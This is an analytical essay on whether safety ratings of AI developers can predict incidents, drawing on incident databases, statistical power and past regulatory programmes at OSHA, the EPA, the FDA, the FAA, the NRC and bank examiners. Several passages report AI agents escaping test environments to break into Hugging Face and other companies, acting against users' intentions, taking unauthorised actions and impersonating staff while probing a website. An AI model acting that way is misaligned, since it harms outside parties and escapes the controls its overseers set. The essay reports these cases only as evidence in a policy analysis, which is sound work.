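Press-based counts of incidents can be checked where the law requires companies to report them. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report a collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, one of the three databases that Allmendinger and colleagues used. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in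 a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which could still be due to chance. Both correlations compare months, so press counts might be better or worse at ranking companies.

The databases also miss what happens inside companies. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. Most may have been harmless, but the episodes at these two companies outnumber the incidents in the merged databases for the whole world.

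Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal models and unpublished information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) deliberately acted against their users' intentions. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the team tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR therefore published no ranking of them that anyone could test.

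### Incidents per what?

To turn these counts into incident rates, researchers need a measure of exposure, and they have not agreed on one for AI. California can use miles driven. For a chatbot, the choices include users, messages, spending and tokens (the chunks of text a model processes).

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to compare the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in the question. The paper's incident index combined press reports, lawsuits and AI companies' own figures, such as the number of accounts Anthropic had banned. Its usage index combined users, messages, tokens and business spending. Both indexes started at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by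 about 80%.

The incident rate still fell when the researchers left out any one source, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which measures of incidents and usage they compare. Press-reported incidents fell by 91% relative to business spending between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's moderation actions, such as removing content, fell by only about 12% relative to its users' messages between 2024 and 2025. Trout and colleagues did not estimate an absolute incident rate, because the available data measure such different things.

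Comparing companies would be even harder. Google's token count is very high because it runs AI on every search, so dividing incidents by tokens would make Google's incident rate look lower than dividing by chatbot users would. The companies' own incident figures also have the same weakness as hospitals' reports because, as Trout and colleagues note, a company that invests more in detecting misuse will find more of it.

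A vendor's claim that its governance software cuts AI incidents by some percentage means little unless the vendor has incident rates for similar companies with and without the software, counted in the same way.

### Why nine companies are not enough

Even if a researcher solved all these problems and had a fair incident rate for each of the nine companies in the index, the correlation between score and incident rate would have to reach about 0.67 in size to pass the usual 5% significance test. The best estimate of the correlation between safety-climate scores and later injuries was −0.24. If the true correlation between index scores and incident rates were −0.25, a study of nine companies would have only about a 10% chance of detecting it.

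For an 80% chance, the number of companies needed is roughly

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh 0.25)² ≈ 3 + (2.80 / 0.255)² ≈ 120

Here 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at 5%, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of success, and artanh converts the correlation to a scale on which its random error roughly follows a bell curve. Detecting a stronger relationship would take fewer companies, about 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and about ten for 0.8. But nothing in the research on software, factories or hospitals suggests that grades of AI developers would reach a correlation of 0.8 in a fair test.

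A statistically significant result from nine companies could also mislead. If the true correlation were 0.25 in size, any significant result would be more than two and a half times too large. A regulator who read only the studies with significant results would think the grades far more useful than they are.

Waiting for more data would be of limited help. The institute publishes its index twice a year, so seven years would produce 126 scores, but they would still describe roughly the same nine companies. If each company stays about as careful as it is now, each new edition will mostly repeat the last. Recording more incidents would make each company's incident rate more accurate, but it wouldn't add any companies to the comparison.

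Poor incident records further increase the number of companies needed. If press counts reflected the true differences between companies as weakly as they tracked monthly collisions in California, a true correlation of −0.25 would shrink to about −0.03, which would take more than 8,000 companies to detect.

Researchers could get a larger sample by comparing teams or product releases within a single developer, as earlier studies did with projects at Motorola and sites at a chemical company, though the result might not apply to differences between developers. The other way is to include organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Reuel and colleagues surveyed 1,000 organisations, which would have been a large enough sample if someone had counted the organisations' incidents over the following year. However, organisations that use AI, such as a bank that buys a chatbot, have different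 accidents from companies that train it.

### Hugging Face, Grok and Trajectory Labs

Without a statistical test, people tend to argue from cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The index published the same month ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June, before the breach.

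This case is weaker evidence against the assessments than it seems. OpenAI got only a C+ for risk assessment, the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies also earn credit in that domain for testing whether their models have dangerous abilities, and the breach began in such a test. A company that never tests whether its agents can hack cannot have an accident during that testing, so OpenAI's high rank may partly reflect greater exposure to this kind of accident.

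A rough calculation shows that one breach at a well-graded company is only weak evidence that the grades are useless. Suppose a company with a good grade has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year, and one with a bad grade has a 20% chance. Three well-graded companies would then have a 27% chance of at least one breach between them. If grades meant nothing and every company had a 15% chance, the figure would be 39%. Someone who initially gave the grades a 50% chance of being useful should lower that to about 41% after hearing of a breach.

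Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had broken into outside companies from supposedly secure environments. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that models in its own cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people in July, though no harm resulted. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), other AI companies disclosed incidents after OpenAI did. The apparent wave of incidents may therefore be partly due to companies disclosing more of them.

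It is also hard to say whose failures these were. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes cases involving four AI developers, in which controls failed at different points. One contractor ran the test environments in three of the cases, but had no part in the Hugging Face breach. An assessment of a developer may give a regulator no information about the developer's contractors. And because those three cases share a contractor, counting them as independent failures by developers would exaggerate the evidence.

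xAI looks like a success for the index, since it got an F and its chatbot Grok has a bad record. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Around the end of that year, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

But xAI's F cannot count as a prediction of the incidents that came before it, though it may predict the next one. In the winter 2025 edition, the last before the investigations, xAI ranked fourth of eight companies with a D, and three others also had a D. That grade was poor, but it did not single out xAI as the company most likely to have a scandal. xAI fell to seventh of nine in the summer 2026 edition, when the reviewers had the companies' incident records. A fair test would also have to include the incidents at Mistral, which scored even lower than xAI.

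*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the group's website and impersonated staff but did not reach any private data. The events happened during an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, a small company that evaluates AI models. Neither the institute nor Stelling and colleagues assessed the company.

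A national government's institute and some of the world's richest AI companies had similar trouble with such tests that summer, so the problem is not limited to small organisations. We can't tell whether small evaluators are more dangerous, because nobody has published how many of them ran comparable tests without incident. The case is better evidence that a regulator who assesses only the big developers will overlook other organisations whose agents can cause trouble.

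### Completing every process and still failing

All these assessments give companies credit for having safety processes. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that a company can complete all its processes and still drift towards disaster. Normalisation of deviance means that people gradually come to accept a practice that breaks their own safety rules, because nothing bad has happened so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

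NASA kept flying the space shuttle even though engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in its booster rockets and had documented it openly. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA would have passed an assessment that checked only whether it had held its safety discussions.

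The shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a crew, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every flight had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about one time in 20. AI companies can also read too much into a safe record when they treat several uneventful releases as proof that the next, more capable model is safe. Regulators can do the same when they ease inspections because a company has had no incidents.

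Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of drift and see all of them in AI companies: pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, specialisation and hierarchy that can keep bad news from the people who could act on it, and oversight that loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on behalf of the aviation regulator before two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. AI companies likewise define, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

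The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how often drift leads to disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures (*Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX) because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Many other organisations work under commercial pressure, hold the same kinds of meetings and never have a catastrophe. Without comparing these organisations too, we cannot tell whether safety processes fail rarely or often. The researchers say that the evidence from AI companies is consistent with drift but does not prove it, since a company that is learning will also revise its policies and lose staff.

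They do suggest a way to tell drift from learning. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about risk. If they are drifting, the wording should become more permissive over time, and changes should follow moves by competitors.

There is some evidence that developers have made their wording more permissive. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found that both had become weaker in places. xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, and Google DeepMind had added a provision allowing it to weigh risk against what competitors have already released. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, some citing competitors.

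This fits drift somewhat better than learning, but the evidence is not decisive. Anthropic published long explanations for its change, and a company can loosen its public wording while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Nobody has yet compared the dates of the revisions with the dates of competitors' releases across the industry.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, companies that use those methods should have fewer incidents, and an assessment that checked for the methods might have some predictive value. However, the report's summary does not give the number of preventable incidents. Knowing about good practice is also evidently not enough to prevent incidents, since one contributor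 came from Trajectory Labs, which had its own incidents three months later.

The two views are compatible if some safety processes work and others don't. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that much AI safety work consists of risk-reduction rituals that nobody has validated. Their example is a model that American health care providers used for identifying patients who needed extra help. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, but they used the cost of past care as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers would still have received the top score on an assessment that asked whether they had considered bias.

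Assessors could reduce this problem by asking what a process has changed. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee on safety, but only 50% for the committee's ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the committee. An assessor with access to the committee's files could count how often its objections had delayed or changed a release. If the count were zero, the assessor would have to read the objections to find out whether the releases had all been safe or the leaders had ignored the committee.

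## What happened when well-run organisations were given lighter treatment?

American regulators have run four programmes that went easier on organisations they considered well run, and the results are mostly discouraging. Two programmes spared approved sites from routine inspections. Most members seem to have had decent records, but both programmes kept members with bad ones, and neither regulator could show that joining made a site safer. A third programme, for medical software, ended before it affected any product decisions. In the fourth, Boeing employees certified much of the company's own work, and some did not pass on safety information about an airliner model that later had two crashes.

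Regulators never have enough inspectors, so they had a sensible reason to spend less time at well-run plants and more at dangerous ones. But this only works if the regulator picks the right organisations and notices when one of them gets worse.

### Workplaces that skip routine inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, set up its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. Most members hold the top rank, called Star. GAO's *OSHA’s Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit for Congress, describes the requirements. A site had to have had committed managers, involved employees, safety training, and ways of finding and controlling hazards for at least a year. Its injury rate had to be below its industry's average, and it could not have committed a wilful violation in the previous three years. Three to five OSHA staff then spent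 about four days at the site, checking injury records and interviewing workers. Volunteers from other member sites did some of this work.

In return, OSHA stopped routinely inspecting the site. The site had the same safety duties as any other, and inspectors still came after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. So the programme relaxed only scrutiny, and perhaps not by much. OSHA re-examined Star sites every three to five years, and most of the roughly 8.6 million workplaces in the United States can expect to see an inspector less often than that.

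The programme may have used more staff time than it saved. OSHA approved 230 new sites in the 2008 fiscal year. With three to five people spending four days on each site, the approvals would have taken 2,760 to 4,600 working days, not counting any re-examinations. GAO concluded that expanding the programme left fewer resources for other workplaces.

OSHA's main evidence that the programme worked was that members reported injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This is weak evidence because a site needed a below-average rate to join, so members would look better than their industries even if the programme had no effect.

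The reported rates were also unreliable. GAO sampled 184 sites and compared the rates they reported with what OSHA's reviewers found. The two differed at 35% of the sites with data. One site reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the rate requirement to pressure them not to report injuries. In almost 80% of cases, OSHA's regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to check workers' medical records.

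Luck also helps small sites qualify, and by 2008, 39% of members had 100 workers or fewer. In an industry that averages 2.4 injuries per 100 workers a year, an average site with 50 workers would have 3.6 injuries in three years, so a site of that size with three or fewer would count as better than average. A site of the same size that is 25% more dangerous than its industry would still have three or fewer about a third of the time.

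OSHA was slow to act when a member's record got worse. In 2007, 12% of members had a three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One site's rate was 10.0 when the average was 2.4. Another had been above average in each of the previous four years and was still a Star site. OSHA's rules required regional offices to make such sites reduce their rates, but the national office did not check whether this happened.

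Sites usually kept their membership even after a worker died. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA let 17 of the sites stay until their next scheduled review, including one that had three separate deaths, and put five on conditional status for a year. Another five left voluntarily, and three were still waiting for OSHA to finish investigating, so OSHA had expelled none of the 30. One site kept its Star rank after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

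A large group of workplaces will have some deaths even if it is safer than average, so these deaths do not show that member sites were unusually dangerous. The part of the programme that GAO examined probably covered around half a million workers on average, so 32 deaths would be roughly one per 100,000 workers a year, compared with a national rate of about four. The comparison is crude because the national figure includes farmers, fishermen and others in dangerous jobs who were unlikely to work at a member site. The deaths are better evidence about OSHA, which had promised to reconsider a site's membership after a death but had no record in its programme files of doing so.

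OSHA did pay for an evaluation, which the polling company Gallup carried out in 2005. Only 34% of the sites completed the questionnaire, nobody verified their answers, and the study did not account for other reasons why injury rates might have changed. GAO judged the findings unreliable. OSHA had no plans for another study because its officials considered the low reported rates proof enough.

In August 2009, OSHA's acting head responded to the audit by ordering the regional offices to make changes that addressed the weaknesses GAO had found (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

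### Performance Track

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled its own programme, Performance Track, on OSHA's. It ran from 2000 to 2009 and admitted 783 sites, including factories, research centres and post offices. A site needed a good legal record, contact with its local community and an environmental management system, which is a set of procedures for tracking and reducing the harm it does to the environment. It also had to choose two to four improvements that the law did not require and commit to making them within three years.

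The EPA relaxed scrutiny of Performance Track members by giving them low priority for routine inspections and letting some report on air pollution less often. It also slightly relaxed one duty by letting some members store hazardous waste for longer. But states carry out most environmental inspections, and according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), only 11 of 57 states and territories were known to offer the lower priority. State inspections of members largely continued as before, so Performance Track provides little evidence about what happens when inspectors stay away.

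The audit is more useful as evidence of whether a regulator can pick out the best organisations. The auditors compared a random sample of 40 members with their industries. Of the 35 that had been inspected, 22 had no compliance problems and 13 did worse than their industry on at least one measure. Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average and five released more.

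Beating the average can be easy because a few heavy polluters can raise it. If nine plants release 10 tons each and a tenth releases 110 tons, the average is 20 tons and nine of the ten plants beat it. But members tended to be large, which should have made their releases higher. Most members were probably decent performers, but nobody could tell whether they were outstanding.

Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, reached a similar conclusion after several years of research, some of it paid for by the EPA. The EPA accepted 75% of applications, and in two of their three analyses the accepted applicants released about three million pounds less toxic waste than those it did not admit. So the screening separated better applicants from worse ones. But the EPA never compared applicants with similar sites that had not applied, so it had no basis for calling its members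 top performers.

Coglianese and Nash also used a ranking of sites by the health risk from their toxic releases. Of 129 members, 83 (64%) were in the riskier half of all ranked sites. The ranking is not adjusted for a site's size, and the same release is rated as more harmful where more people live nearby, so this result does not mean the members were badly run.

To find out what did distinguish members, the researchers compared five of them with five similar sites that had never applied. All ten had clean recent records and some form of environmental management system. The researchers had matched the sites on compliance history, so the comparison could not have shown that members obeyed the law better. The differences they found were in attitude. Managers at member sites enjoyed dealing with regulators and community groups, and their bosses liked voluntary programmes. Managers at the other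 sites mostly wanted to obey the law and get on with business.

A survey with 678 responses pointed the same way. In the table, the first four rows are averages on a five-point scale.

| Survey question | Applied to Performance Track | Never applied |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of recognition as a top performer | 4.19 | 3.58 |
| Importance of exemption from inspections | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| How often the site asks community or environmental groups for their views | 3.1 | 2.3 |
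| Own environmental performance compared with others | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Active in another voluntary programme | 75% | 31% |

Applicants cared more about recognition than companies in the wider sample did, but no more about avoiding inspections. Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverts". This is self-selection, meaning that members differ from non-members because of who chose to join. An extroverted company may also be well run, but a regulator that wants to find well-run companies will miss those that don't seek recognition. The survey's response rates were only 33% among applicants and 21% in the wider sample, and extroverts may be more willing to answer surveys.

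The EPA's experience with management systems shows the risk of judging maturity from paperwork. Its staff and a contractor read every application and rejected only 6% of applicants because of problems with their systems. When officials visited 24 members in 2003, they found that 15 had substandard systems. The EPA then required an independent assessment before a site could join, and the problems became less common.

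Of the 30 sites in the auditors' sample that had completed a three-year cycle, only two had met all their commitments, and the typical site had met half. The EPA replied, reasonably, that it had encouraged members to set goals so ambitious that they might miss them. The sampled sites had improved by an average of 16% on the measures they had committed to improve. But they chose those measures themselves, and a site could cut its water use while its air pollution got worse. Similar sites outside the programme may also have improved.

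As of January 2007, the EPA had asked 45 sites to leave the programme, 20 for failing to submit reports and 25 for inadequate management systems. As of August 2006, it had not removed any site for breaking environmental law, although members had paid about $6 million in penalties over five years.

Of the 500 sites that the EPA's database listed as members, 67 had been breaking some environmental rule for more than a year in total over the previous three years. All 20 sites with a current significant violation were among those 67. The EPA Office of Inspector General suggested that the EPA could use these records to anticipate significant violations. That may be right, but the overlap doesn't test prediction, because the office looked at both figures at the same time and a significant violation that has lasted more than a year counts towards both.

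The EPA closed the programme in May 2009, a few months after a change of administration. The agency's new head, Lisa Jackson, had already dismissed it as window-dressing. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, published later, was less critical. It describes the programme's ideas, design and implementation as having had mixed success, and urges the EPA to keep looking for new approaches.

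### Appraising the company instead of the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device before a company can sell it. This suits software badly, because developers may want to change it every few weeks. In 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could appraise a company once, then ask fewer questions about each of its products and monitor how they performed in use. Companies would still have had to sell safe and effective products.

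FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains how the appraisals worked. Officials examined 12 aspects of a company, including its leadership, how it handled risks to patients and how it controlled changes to its code. They also collected 250 possible measures of performance, such as complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update. They noticed that some companies could show that staff followed the written process. More mature ones could show that they monitored their results, and the most mature could show that they had changed a product or process because of those results.

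Nine companies volunteered. The FDA could not easily include more, because American law requires federal agencies to get special approval before collecting the same information from ten or more organisations.

In one test, the FDA took products it had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Brief summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not taken part in an appraisal. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either the full details or a simple statement that the company had passed. In another test, it prepared mock applications based on the new approach to compare with its normal review. Few suitable products were available, and the FDA decided this was not the best way to test the idea. Every product still went through the normal process.

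The FDA found that it could learn some things about a company once and apply them to several products instead of repeating the work. But it could not yet identify any low-risk products for which appraising the company would be enough. For moderate-risk products, an appraisal could not always replace a review of whether the product was secure and worked for patients. Product reviews were especially valuable for risky or novel products.

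The same division would make sense for AI. A regulator could examine once how a developer controls changes to its code, then skip that part of the paperwork for each release. But the regulator would still need evidence from tests of each new model, because it can't tell from a good process whether the model will help someone make a weapon.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 mainly because it lacked the legal power to run the programme, so the pilot's end is not evidence that appraising companies doesn't work. The agency had used a legal route meant for new kinds of device, and any special conditions it set for one device would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies it had never appraised. It also could not require participants to provide extra information. The trade publication RAPS reports that at least one expert had warned the agency about its legal authority early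 on.

There is no evidence that giving well-run organisations lighter treatment works. The FDA assumed that rigorous processes produce safe software, and did not test whether products from highly rated companies harmed fewer patients. It began the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and admitted that the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

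The agency has since pursued a related idea for drug factories, called quality management maturity. Its assessors rate how far a factory goes beyond the legal minimum, for instance by planning for disruptions and involving employees in quality. One aim is to prevent drug shortages, which often begin with quality problems at a factory. Participation is voluntary, and factories with good ratings must still follow the ordinary manufacturing rules.

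### Boeing's power to certify its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it has long let people in the industry do some of the checking. Under the current system, a manufacturer with enough experience, qualified staff and approved procedures can run a unit whose members approve work on the FAA's behalf. The aircraft must still meet the same safety standards, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking.

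The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings set off this software on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

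The House Transportation Committee's final report blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020) summarises the findings as failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report's phrase "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

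The delegation was part of the problem. The magazine Business Jet Traveler reports that investigators found inherent conflicts of interest and several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not give it information that could have made the aircraft safer. One of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, about two years before the first crash, but did not tell the FAA. Boeing did not change the design enough to address the concerns.

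Boeing also did not disclose a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee called it inexcusable to withhold this, but found that no rule had required Boeing to share it. A regulator that relies on a company's own checks therefore needs a clear rule about what the company must report.

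This is strong evidence that delegation can hide a problem from the regulator, but weaker evidence of how often that happens. Manufacturers have certified many other aircraft under delegation, and flying became much safer over the same decades. We also cannot know whether FAA engineers would have caught the fault if they had done all the work themselves. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, though much of it relies on Boeing's and the FAA's own records.

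Congress changed the system in December 2020 without abolishing it. Manufacturers must now disclose more information about safety-critical systems, the FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors face penalties for interfering with those employees. In 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised its unit but that the unit's members could still face retaliation.

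The FAA has also adjusted one of Boeing's delegated powers in response to the company's conduct. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each newly built MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, on alternate weeks. This lets the agency compare its own inspections with Boeing's and take the power back if Boeing's are worse.

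### Who joined, who checked and who lost their status

The four programmes differed most in who did the checking and in what happened after something went wrong.

| Programme | Who applied | Who verified | When a decline would come to light | Whether the regulator withdrew status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Sites with low reported injury rates | OSHA staff, with volunteers from other members | In the site's annual report, at a review every three to five years, or after an accident or complaint | It expelled none of the 30 sites with deaths |
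| Performance Track | Sites that valued recognition | EPA staff and a contractor, mostly on paper; later also independent assessors | In the site's annual report, or on a visit to about 10% of members a year | It removed 45 sites, though none for violations by August 2006 |
| Software precertification | Nine volunteers | FDA staff | Through continuous monitoring, which never came into full use | There was no status to withdraw |
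| Boeing's delegation | A manufacturer with long experience | Boeing employees, under FAA oversight | After two crashes in the case of the MAX | The FAA took back some powers but kept the delegation |

OSHA and the EPA both relied on members to report their own decline, but a careless site is the least likely to notice or admit one. Buyers had the same problem with defence suppliers that relaxed after earning a CMMI rating.

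OSHA and the EPA also had reasons not to expel members. OSHA's national office gave each region a target for new members, and EPA officials wanted their programme to grow. Each expulsion would have set back these goals and suggested that the agency had chosen badly. The FAA had a different reason for caution, since ending Boeing's delegation would have left it with far more work than its staff could do. A regulator considering lighter treatment for trusted AI developers should therefore ask beforehand whether it would be willing and able to end that treatment.

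Attracting more members was hard anyway. Coglianese and Nash observe that a programme with generous rewards needs strict entry requirements, which put applicants off, and that making entry easier means offering less. Performance Track attracted less than 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 American sites with environmental permits. This may be less of a problem in AI, where a handful of companies develop the most powerful models and a regulator could appraise each company, whether or not it volunteered.

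OSHA and the EPA could have learned more from their programmes by continuing to inspect a random sample of exempt sites. They could then have compared serious violations there with those at similar sites outside the programme to judge whether the exemption was justified, and they would have learned of a higher violation rate before anyone died. There are too few AI developers for random inspections to produce useful statistics, but inspections would still give a trusted developer a reason to keep its standards up between appraisals.

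## What happened when badly run organisations faced closer control?

Closer control of badly run organisations has a better record than lighter treatment of well-run ones. Random workplace inspections reduced injuries by about 9%, and stricter bank examiners closed failing banks about a year sooner and at less cost to the deposit insurance fund. Bank ratings, which partly reflect the quality of management, also identify most banks that are within a year of failing. But regulators can be slow to act. Examiners marked down Silicon Valley Bank's management less than seven months before the bank collapsed in 2023, and they were still drafting an enforcement agreement when it failed.

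### Persuasion first

Many regulators begin with persuasion and get tougher if that fails. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out this approach, called responsive regulation, in a 1992 book. They drew it as a pyramid, with the gentle measures that regulators use most at the base and the severe ones at the top. If an AI developer skipped a required test, for instance, an official might phone the company, then send a formal warning, then fine it, and finally stop it releasing models. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls responsive regulation arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

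The pyramid lets regulators treat organisations differently without rating their maturity. A company moves up if it ignores warnings, however excellent its paperwork, so a badly run company that fixes its mistakes when asked stays at the base. This is an advantage because maturity and culture scores predict accidents only weakly.

However, the approach needs a credible threat. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive Regulation* that companies cooperate at the base of the enforcement pyramid because they know the regulator can escalate. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (2005), he concedes that the "big stick" at the top is expensive. The FAA had this problem with Boeing because it lacked the staff to take over the company's certification work.

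The main objection to escalation is that the regulator learns from failures, and some failures are too serious to allow even once. A warning can improve a nursing home that serves cold meals, but it is no use after a reactor has melted down. Escalation also takes time. If each of four steps takes six months, a regulator needs two years to get through them.

Regulators can partly address this by escalating at warning signs, before anyone has been hurt, though this works only for hazards that give a warning. Braithwaite also describes starting at the base as a presumption, which seems to leave room for starting higher when the danger is great. A regulator can also enforce gradually while making the duty strict from the outset. Nobody may start up a nuclear reactor without a licence, however cooperative they are. An AI regulator could likewise require every developer to test for dangerous abilities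 before a release, and use persuasion for late reports and untidy records.

### Five columns for nuclear reactors

Since 2000, the NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, has stepped up its response when a plant shows warning signs. Its earlier system rated each reactor only about once every two years, and a bad score led to little more than observation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on a watch list.

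Under the current system, the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC assesses every reactor each quarter using performance indicators and inspection findings. The plant's owner compiles nearly 20 indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC validates them. If inspectors find a fault, such as a broken backup pump, NRC analysts estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. They grade the finding green if the increase is below 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000 and red above that. Each indicator also gets a colour.

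The colours determine the reactor's column in a table called the action matrix, and the column determines how the NRC responds. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, tracks every reactor's column from 2000 to 2023 and describes who responds at each stage.

| Column | One way to get there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every result is green | Routine inspections |
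| 2 | One white result | The regional office checks that the owner has found and fixed the cause |
| 3 | One yellow result | The regional office inspects more widely |
| 4 | One red result | Headquarters gets involved, and a large team examines the whole plant |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The owner may not run the reactor |

Several white results can have the same effect as one yellow or red. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, two indicators turned white after a series of unplanned shutdowns in 2013, which put the plant in column 3 by early 2014. Inspectors came late that year and found that the owner, Entergy, had not properly understood or corrected the causes, so Pilgrim stayed in column 3. In September 2015 the NRC issued a white finding because Entergy had failed to deal with a faulty pressure-relief valve, and Pilgrim moved to column 4. It was back in column 1 by March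 2019, and closed for good that May because Entergy had decided years earlier that it was losing too much money.

Pilgrim kept running in column 4 for about three and a half years, with the same safety duties as before but far more inspectors.

### Where safety culture comes in

A poor safety culture does not by itself move a reactor to another column, because the designers of the process expected a bad culture to show up in the indicators and findings anyway. When inspectors find a problem, they record whether it came from one of three general weaknesses: human performance, failure to find and fix problems, or staff who don't feel free to raise concerns. If the same weakness keeps turning up, the NRC tells the owner to deal with it.

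This assumption failed in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had been in column 1. Its managers had put production ahead of safety for years, and neither the indicators nor the inspectors had revealed the resulting damage.

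The NRC responded by giving culture a larger role, though still a secondary one. Since 2006, the owner of a reactor in column 4 has had to commission an independent assessment of its safety culture, which the NRC then checks. The NRC therefore uses culture mainly to explain why a plant is performing badly. This is reasonable, because the survey of 63 nuclear sites found only a modest correlation between measured culture and the level of oversight. But it would not have helped at Davis-Besse, because that plant had no bad results to explain.

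It is hard to tell whether the process prevents accidents. The NRC moved the whole industry to it in 2000, so there is no comparison group, and American reactors had already gone two decades without core damage.

### Rating a bank's management

Bank examiners act on their opinion of how well a bank is run. American regulators use a rating system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay depositors who want their money) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. To rate management, they consider factors such as the board's oversight, internal controls, audits and whether managers act on earlier recommendations. The management score is close to a maturity rating, and the law attaches consequences to it.

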